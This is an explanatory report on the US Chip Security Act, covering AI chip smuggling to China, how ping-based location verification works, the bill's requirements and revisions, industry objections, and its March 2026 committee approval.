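# The Chip Security Act: location checks for exported AI chips

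## Chip smuggling and how a chip's location can be checked

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require some way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have gone where they should not. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026. By November, negotiators were trying to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). It was not yet law on 6 December 2026.

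### Export controls and diversion

Export controls are US rules that require a licence for, or forbid, the sale of certain goods to certain countries or users. The US first applied them to advanced AI chips in 2022, to preserve a technological lead over China and to limit military uses of AI, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The chip controls cover specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100, which companies buy in the thousands to develop AI models, but not the graphics cards in gaming PCs. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government lifted the H20 restriction that July, and on 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, the most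 powerful AI chip yet cleared for that market, according to McGuire in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and enforces the controls. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and checks on overseas buyers. None of these sources gives BIS continuous information on where the chips are. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

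Diversion is the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. Two features of the trade make it easier. Factories outside the US make most of these chips, so American police and customs officers rarely have a chance to stop one. Designers also often sell through intermediaries, and a chip that passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller may be diverted at any of those sales. In the largest indictment so far, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of directing $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that could not store or use so much of it. Brokers then allegedly moved most of the servers to China.

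Sometimes a buyer's registration outside China disguises who is getting the chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company now under investigation, passed to a newly registered Singapore owner in November 2023, three weeks after Commerce had blocked sales to firms headquartered in China wherever they operated. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had almost no money and no experience of running data centres, yet bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and that its suppliers needed no licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Since 16 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Other routes remain. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, some through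 university purchases and some through Southeast Asia.

### How many chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its author. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. It put the two-year total at 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier published a closer figure, 452,000, but it measures computing power, expressed as the number of H100s that would supply it. Zakaria put the number of actual chips at 378,000.

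Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it built a database of diversion cases from indictments and press investigations, which adds up to about 157,000 chips. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that may prove false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips had come to light, with a median of 25%. Second, it estimated sales in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers seek customers openly. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Measured in H100-equivalents, the first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

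The rough agreement between the two is only somewhat reassuring. Every hundred known chips would imply a thousand diverted chips if investigators have found 10% of them, but only 125 if they have found 80%, and Epoch concedes that it cannot tell from the evidence which rate is right. The published estimates are also not independent of one another. Epoch took its dealer ranges largely from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria's projection started from the same work. Part of the underlying evidence is a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings, data that Grunewald and Fist themselves call "patchy and likely unreliable". It is reasonable to believe that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but the 466,000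 figure is the middle of a model's output, and nobody has counted close to that many.

### Inspection, attestation and timing

Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is. The methods fall into three groups, which differ mainly in whom the regulator has to trust.

In an on-site inspection or inventory, someone visits the data centre and matches the hardware against the records. This can establish which building a chip is in, down to the rack, which no remote method can do. It cannot show where a missing chip has gone, or where a chip that is present will be next month. For example, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a strong reason to open an investigation, but it does not show that any of the chips are in China.

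Inspections are also much less effective when the owner knows the date in advance. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen described press findings that smugglers with notice of a visit had passed off other servers as the ones they had already shipped to China. Rehman argues that inspectors should therefore come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do.

Owner attestation is a cheaper method, in which the owner declares where the chips are and may support the declaration with a video tour or records from inventory software. It helps honest companies keep track of their chips, and prosecutors can later use a false declaration as evidence. But it works least well against smugglers, because a shell company will attest to whatever address is on its paperwork. An owner can also falsify a position that the chip reports from GPS by feeding the receiver a false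 signal, and the real signal often fails to get through a data centre's walls.

Ping-based location verification checks where a chip is by timing a signal, which can't travel faster than light, instead of relying on the owner's word. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the idea for AI chips. They judged it much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and cheap because it needs only software. Under their scheme, the owner still has to prove roughly where each chip is, and the timed signal makes that proof credible.

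### How the timing works

A trusted server in a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that nobody could have predicted, so that nobody can have prepared the answer. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which tells it that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel out and back in that time, so:

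distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and receives its reply 4 milliseconds later. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The 600 km limit is loose, because the chip spends part of the 4 milliseconds computing its signature. Signals also cover only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, as the post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out, which would lower the limit to 400 km.

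The same calculation gives the time limit for passing the check. To show that a chip is not beyond a border at a known distance, the reply must arrive in less time than light would take to travel to that border and back, which is about 13 milliseconds between Singapore and Hainan.

A slow reply proves very little. At 40 milliseconds, the formula allows any distance up to 6,000 km, so the chip could be in Beijing or in the building next to the server. Congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy machine can all delay a reply, and *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* warns that there will be false alarms if the regulator treats every late reply as a sign of smuggling. The test can therefore rule out smuggling but not prove it. Fist told Reuters that it would sort the world's chips into those very likely not smuggled and those that deserve a closer look.

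This asymmetry makes cheating harder, because an owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. Tampering with the timing can therefore only widen the area where the chip might be. Mulligan notes that a chip whose possible locations suddenly span the globe would attract attention for that reason alone.

The distance from one server is not enough to distinguish Singapore from Malaysia, since Kuala Lumpur is well inside the 600 km circle. Using several servers narrows the chip's location to the area where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can search for the most likely position given a set of such distances. It treats chips close to a controlled country's border as the hard case, where the regulator may also want other network evidence. Estimates of the achievable precision vary. Fist spoke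 of identifying the country, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims about 50 miles. Earlier research that Mulligan cites suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a network concentrated around the likely smuggling routes could be smaller.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the technique has already been demonstrated on H100s, although the chip industry has called it infeasible. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres. Google doesn't have to deal with a hostile owner when it tracks its own chips, but an export regulator would.

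### CSET's comparison

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory tools, and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. By these criteria, most forms of owner's attestation are not enough on their own.

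To choose between the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This ranking holds under many different assumptions, but it is still a simulated result, and the model counts detections, not chips kept out of China.

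*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), also from IAPS, estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, so even the highest estimate for a year of landmark servers equals the price of about 400 chips. Pinging the chips again adds little cost and, unlike another inspection, doesn't require sending people to data centres.

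Feldgoise nonetheless told Tavenner that the ping-based method has "serious limitations". One is that it works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. A chip stolen in transit sends no reply, but neither does one waiting in a warehouse, so BIS would need to know where each chip should be and decide how long it may go without replying.

Another weakness is that someone who extracted a chip's key could produce its signature, which the whole scheme assumes only the chip can do. Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where removing it would take highly specialised tools, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Mulligan. Someone with physical possession of the chip and enough at stake might still manage it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead.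 They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. For now, the obvious way to check a suspicious signature is to have an inspector look at the machine. This fits the conclusion of CSET's companion cost study, which favours a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

Feldgoise expects location checks to have two benefits. Chips found outside their intended locations would give BIS leads to investigate and help it write better-targeted rules, and smugglers would have to spend money on getting around the checks. Some smugglers would presumably give up, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many. BIS would also need staff to follow up on the leads, and Mulligan describes the agency as badly underfunded.

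A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If all of Megaspeed's processors had stayed in Malaysia, they would have responded to pings on time whether or not a Chinese company was behind the purchase.

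## May 2025: the bill as introduced, its sponsors and their reasons

On 5 May 2025, ten days before the Chip Security Act reached the House, Reuters reported that one of its future sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned to propose more ambitious rules. Chips would have to be trackable, so that officials could check them against their export licences, and would not start up unless they were properly licensed. Foster, who had designed several chips as a physicist, thought that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The startup lock would be harder to build, but Foster wanted to start discussing it with chipmakers.

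A location check gives BIS a lead on a smuggled chip but leaves the chip working. A lock would make the chip useless to whoever received it, even if officials never found it. But a lock would be riskier, because a fault could shut down a lawful customer's data centre.

The bill would require only tracking. It left the lock to a study, in which the Commerce Department would examine, among other things, "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That phrase could cover a lock or something milder that slows the chip down. Foster's idea could still become a requirement without another vote in Congress, because if Commerce judged such a method appropriate, it would have to require it on later exports.

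### Two bills and nine sponsors

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, was the first to introduce the bill, and he did so alone. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), numbered S. 1705, and Cotton's press release are both dated 8 May, but The Hill's *Cotton unveils legislation requiring location verification for advanced AI chip exports* (2025) dates the introduction to 9 May. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

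Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3447, on 15 May, and it went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Huizenga chairs the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees BIS. *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*, from Huizenga's office, lists eight original House sponsors including him, four Republicans and four Democrats, most of them with relevant committee posts. John Moolenaar (Republican, Michigan) and Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) were the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China. Rick Crawford (Republican, Arkansas) chaired the House Intelligence Committee, on which Darin LaHood (Republican, Illinois) and Josh Gottheimer (Democrat, New Jersey) also sat. LaHood was also on the China committee, and Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) was on Foreign Affairs.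 Foster, the fourth Democrat, contributed technical knowledge.

### What the introduced text required

The two texts are nearly identical. Both cover chips in classes 3A090 and 3A001.z of the US export-control list, and computers and other products in classes 4A090 and 4A003.z. Classes 3A090 and 4A090 are the main ones for advanced AI hardware, and the "z" classes cover products that belong elsewhere on the list but perform equally well. Both texts also cover successor classes, so Commerce could not remove a chip from the bill just by renumbering its class. It could still change the bill's coverage by changing the performance limits that define the classes.

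| Duty | Who carries it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Require location verification on covered chips before export | Commerce makes the rule | 180 days after enactment |
| Report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Holders of an export licence or other authorisation | "Promptly", under a rule due within 180 days |
| Assess further security mechanisms and report to Congress | Commerce, with the Defense Department in the Senate text only | One year after enactment |
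| Require any further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce | Two years after it completes the assessment |
| Keep a register of chips, their locations and their end-users | Commerce, if it chooses; it may make licence holders supply the information | None |
| Review newly developed mechanisms | Commerce, with the Defense Department in the Senate text only | Two years after enactment, then annually for three years |

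The location requirement applies before anyone exports a covered chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore not apply to chips already abroad until their owners shipped or transferred them again. The bill doesn't specify who must add the location mechanism. In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), the House sponsors described this as a job for chip manufacturers, but a server maker could also add some mechanisms.

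Both texts leave the choice of technology open. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the location check must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The product itself has to carry the mechanism, so inspections alone would not be enough. Companies would have only 180 days to comply, which would leave them little choice but to use what existing chips can already do, perhaps with a firmware update. Further mechanisms have a longer timetable because chipmakers plan each new generation years ahead, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025).

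Shao (2026), in a student note for a New York University law journal, criticises "feasible and appropriate" as too vague. Shao argues that the phrase lets Commerce adopt future inventions, but pushes it towards current methods with known security weaknesses if Congress acts before better ones are on sale. The second point is stronger than the first, because the bill ties feasibility to the date of enactment. This leaves little room in the basic requirement for later inventions, which would have to come in through the assessment and the annual reviews.

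Commerce's assessment would have to cover ways of disabling smuggled chips, protection against tampering, and "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computation a chip is running. For each method, Commerce would have to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of introducing new vulnerabilities, and what an adversary would pay to defeat it at scale. The last estimate matters because a safeguard that smugglers can remove for $100 per chip would deter almost nobody when the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

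The bill requires Commerce to make sure that chips have a location mechanism, but it does not require anyone to run the landmark servers, ping a chip at any set interval or pass on the results. Commerce "may" verify where a chip is and who owns it, and "may" keep the register. Without it, BIS would often have no expected location to compare with a chip's reply. Commerce could therefore comply with the bill and still learn very little about where chips are, if it had few staff or little enthusiasm for the law.

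The bill addresses privacy in one line, an instruction to "prioritize confidentiality" that applies only to the further mechanisms. Cotton's summary implies that it covers all the mechanisms. The bill sets no penalties of its own, which Shao also criticises. Commerce could presumably write the new duties into its existing export regulations and punish violations under those, but the bill does not require it to.

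### A server licensed for Malaysia

Suppose an American company has a licence to ship a server to a data centre in Malaysia. Eight months later, a technician in Shenzhen asks the company for help with a machine that has the same serial number. The company now appears to have "credible information" that the server is in the wrong place, and the bill would require it to report this promptly to the head of BIS. It would also have to report if the technician's employer is not the user named in the licence application, or if there is evidence that someone tried to disable the location software.

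The company would not have to recover the server or shut it down. BIS could then ping the chips, open an investigation or do nothing. The bill also does not require companies to look for such cases, so a company that never checked its serial numbers would have nothing to report.

Ping results would raise harder questions about what counts as credible. A reply within 2 milliseconds to a landmark in Hong Kong would put the chip no more than 300 km from that city, and so outside Malaysia. A slow reply to a landmark in Singapore could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen, or that it is in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The bill does not specify whether slow replies, or months without a reply, count as "credible information", so Commerce would have to decide in its regulations.

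Under current rules, an exporter that discovers its own past breach can choose whether to report it. Wise, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises such companies to consider voluntary self-disclosure. The bill would require a report even from an exporter that had done nothing wrong.

The example assumes a licence. The licence rule that applies to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad also covers firms from other arms-embargoed countries and from Macau, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) explains. But when Congress received the bill, a buyer that was Malaysian on paper could often obtain the same server without anyone applying for a licence. Under the bill, the chips in such a sale would still need a location mechanism. However, the bill requires reports only from people who have received "a license or other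 authorization", and it defines a wrong location or user by comparison with the application. A seller that never had to apply might therefore owe no report. This is a serious gap, because Megaspeed's suppliers were in that position.

### The sponsors' argument

The bill's sponsors argued that smuggling defeats the export controls. Their main evidence was *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025 by the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi led. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose AI systems had become strong competitors to American ones. The committee cited an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. It also pointed to Singapore, which accounted for a significant portion of Nvidia's reported sales but received shipments worth less than 2% of the company's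 revenue. Singaporean police had raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people.

The 60,000 figure is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks. Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China until April 2025, so half of the chips may have arrived lawfully, and the committee acknowledged that Nvidia had designed many of the others to comply with the rules. The Singapore figures are suspicious but not conclusive, because a company can lawfully invoice a customer in one country and ship to another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went much further and told reporters there was "no evidence" of AI chip smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). Later indictments and estimates have made his claim very hard to defend.

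Smuggling does not necessarily defeat the export controls. Huizenga gave some evidence of this at a budget hearing in June 2025, when he quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, 2025). If the bans still hurt DeepSeek, they were working to some extent, and the bill's purpose is better described as closing a gap in them.

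The sponsors also believed that existing checks miss much of the smuggling. Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after sale, and the China committee found that BIS's budget had not grown as fast as its duties. Huizenga later gave an example in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). In 2024, the Chinese company Huawei smuggled components from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, enough for the equivalent of 1.5 million of its most advanced AI chips. The US government found out only because a technology blog noticed and told BIS.

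The Huawei case is good evidence that BIS has poor information, but it does little to support location checks. The components were for Huawei's own processors, and Huawei would hardly have fitted those with a mechanism that reports their location to an American regulator. More investigators might have helped. Huizenga said that the House had supported a 77% increase in BIS's budget, while the Senate agreed to only 23%.

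Location checks are more promising for Nvidia's chips. *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (Reynolds, 2025) describes Foster's proposal to confirm that a chip is in a data centre by sending it a cryptographic challenge. The chip would return a signed reply, which ping-based verification also relies on. It is less clear how much smuggling this would reveal, and the sponsors' claims differed. The bill opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that security mechanisms "may help with the detection of smuggling". Huizenga told the 2026 hearing that with the bill, DeepSeek "can never again use the black market". The bill's cautious wording is much easier to defend, because a disconnected chip answers no pings and a determined smuggler may find ways around the check.

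The last premise is that better chip security would allow freer exports. The bill's sense of Congress section anticipates "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Cotton made the same case in his statement, promising wider access to American technology without harming national security.

Under the bill's operative text, Commerce's annual reviews would give Congress any recommendations it had for relaxing controls on chips with approved mechanisms, but nobody would have to act on them. The provision also refers to mechanisms that meet the later, secondary requirements, not to the basic location check. If Commerce decided that no secondary mechanisms were needed, it is unclear which chips could qualify for looser controls.

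### Why both camps could support it

The China committee had recommended making companies install location verification to get a licence for restricted chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion to China. The bill extended this requirement to covered chips going to any foreign country, which was a gain for members whose main concern was China. Congressman Darin LaHood presented the bill as a way to keep American technology out of "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] propaganda machines, like DeepSeek" (Office of Congressman Darin LaHood, *LaHood, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

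Members who wanted to sell more chips abroad had a different reason to support the bill. If the US approved larger exports to more countries, a way to check that the chips had stayed there would make those approvals easier to defend. The timing strengthened this reason. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) noted that the Trump administration had just rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have regulated the global flow of AI chips, and had not announced a replacement. In the same week, Trump was announcing deals to send chips to the Middle East, over the objections of some officials.

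Huizenga backed both a programme to spread American AI abroad and tighter enforcement against China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he said that the subcommittee oversees both BIS and the part of Commerce that promotes exports.

The bill would give those who wanted stricter enforcement a mandatory rule within 180 days, while those who wanted freer trade could wait up to two years for a report that might recommend it. Commerce could also use the location data to argue for tighter licensing in any country where many chips had gone missing.

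## June 2025 to March 2026: objections, a rewritten bill and a 42–0 committee vote

The bill's sponsors had offered something to both camps in Congress, but chip companies and trade groups opposed it. They argued that a location mechanism would weaken the chips' security, that nobody had shown it would work at scale, and that it would burden exporters and deter their customers. The sponsors rewrote the bill in the summer of 2025, partly to meet these objections, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another revised version in March 2026.

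### Security holes and kill switches

Nvidia wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes and endorses Nvidia's line but argues that ping-based verification involves none of the three. The software that answers a ping would run separately from the customer's computations and could not read the data, and a chip in the wrong country would keep working.

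Critics have also compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read the messages it protected. The comparison fits pings poorly, since a reply reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. New software can still have bugs, but the Action Fund points out that pings would use security features Nvidia's chips already have, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

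The objection is stronger against what might follow the location check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a backdoor to make American chips useless, but this warning is about proposals from the research organisations RAND and CNAS, including a licence that users would have to renew periodically to keep their chips computing. The bill required none of these, though as introduced it could have led to a mandatory lock through Commerce's study of further mechanisms. Foster still wants such a lock, and he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

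The sponsors' answer appears in a draft substitute dated 15 July 2025. It dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, along with the study of workload verification. It also added a clause that neither introduced bill had, which is the earliest known version of the bill's language on kill switches. Under this clause, nobody may read the Act as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.)

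This clause doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it leaves open whether Commerce could choose to require one. The Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches therefore goes further than the clause does. The draft also still let Commerce study any other method it thought appropriate.

The group's privacy argument has a similar weakness. The July draft kept the optional Commerce register, for which licence holders might have to supply location data, yet the group maintains that this data would stay with the companies unless they had a diversion to report.

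### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, announced its opposition on 3 March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Technology and chip trade associations had made a longer case to the committee in July 2025. They argued that nobody had tested location verification at a global scale or against hostile owners. They also argued that chips in many data centres could not answer a ping because the centres are "air-gapped", with little or no connection to the internet. They wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to study the question before Congress required anything.

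Supporters point to a working prototype on Nvidia's H100. A small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). The foundation, a think tank that backs the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that the checks would still deter large smuggling operations, because anyone filling a data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This argument is less convincing if smugglers could use one software flaw on all the chips instead of having to tamper with each one separately.

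The Action Fund calls the demand for large-scale proof a "Catch-22", because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of it as a reason for doubt. That is only partly fair, since a chipmaker or a large cloud company could run a trial on tens of thousands of chips without a law requiring it. It would show how often honest owners' chips fail the check, but would provide little evidence about owners who are trying to cheat. Calling the checks infeasible therefore looks wrong, at least for connected chips, but they are still untested on the owners the bill is most concerned with.

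Nvidia seems less doubtful than its trade association. The Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review, published on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

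This account relies on the recollection of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The account is plausible because it fits the statement that the Action Fund quotes. But even if Foster's recollection is exact, Nvidia might be able to build a location check without being able to build one that a smuggler can't defeat. Foster also told the magazine that he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such measures voluntarily, according to Newsroom America.

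### The burden on exporters and buyers

Neuffer also warned that costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues more narrowly that a government mandate would make buyers think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. On this view, foreign customers might distrust a tracking feature required by US law even if they would accept the same feature when Nvidia sold it to them.

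The Action Fund replies that without location checks, the US must either block sales to regions with a high risk of smuggling, which encourages buyers there to turn to Chinese technology, or sell freely and let some of the chips reach China. It says checks would let the US sell more chips to trusted countries. In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also argued in a letter that the bill would make American chip firms more competitive. NBC News covered the letter, and Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* excerpted it. The six companies would presumably gain business from the bill.

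There is little evidence about how buyers would react, and the bill doesn't require Commerce to allow freer exports. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects Commerce to deny more export licences under the committee's version, but thinks this would affect very few additional people and companies.

The CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also estimates that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. The estimate covers only companies that need no export licence but would have to give Commerce information on request. It leaves out the cost of securing licensed chips, probably the largest part of the industry's total cost, because conditions on an export licence do not legally count as mandates.

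The CBO expects the bill to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees who would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no money for landmark servers, so companies that chose pings would apparently have to pay for them.

### The rest of the July draft

The introduced bill required covered chips to be "outfitted with" a location mechanism. The July draft required only that a mechanism "secure" them, and listed four kinds that would qualify:

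- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- pings from a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence".

This answered much of the industry's case. An air-gapped data centre could use audits, an American cloud company could certify the chips in its own buildings abroad, and another new clause made clear that the Act did not require Commerce to mandate location hardware. When Neuffer attacked "on-chip mechanisms" eight months later, the sponsors had already drafted a version that did not require them, though the introduced text was still the official one. But the same flexibility meant that a company could comply without pinging a chip, even though CSET found that pings detect at least as many diverted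 chips per dollar as inspections.

The draft also addressed the concern about competitors. Commerce could apply US controls to foreign-made chips if it judged this necessary to keep American chips competitive. It would do so through a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. If so many foreign chips were still available that the Act was failing in its purpose, Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. This would be a large exception, because Commerce itself would decide when the conditions were met.

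Huizenga prepared nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), time-stamped 29 August, names him as the member offering it but is still labelled "Discussion Draft" and is plainly unfinished. One deadline reads "Not later than ??", and in a note the drafter asks what record the companies are supposed to help maintain. The draft also gave Commerce two years to complete its assessment of further mechanisms but only one year to report the results to Congress. The amendment did not become law, and the bill went back to the ordinary committee process.

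### The Supermicro case and the vote

In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. Cotton and Huizenga described the scheme in a letter of 20 March to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). The defendants allegedly built dummy servers, used hair dryers to remove the labels from the real ones, and stuck them on the dummies to fool auditors.

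Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to start requiring technical measures against diversion at once, while Congress worked on the bill. They evidently believed that Commerce could already do this. If they were right, the bill's main effect on the basic requirement would be to make it mandatory.

A second case followed on 25 March, the day before the committee met. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes it as a plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly nine times the price per chip in the Supermicro case, so the 600 items were more likely servers containing several chips each.

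Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Supermicro case had given the effort to pass the bill new urgency. The case is much stronger evidence for pings than for the bill as a whole, because the rewritten bill let companies use audits instead. The alleged trick worked because auditors relied on labels, and a dummy server without the real chip could not have signed a cryptographic challenge. Audits could also detect dummy servers if Commerce's rules required each machine to sign a challenge while the auditors were in the room.

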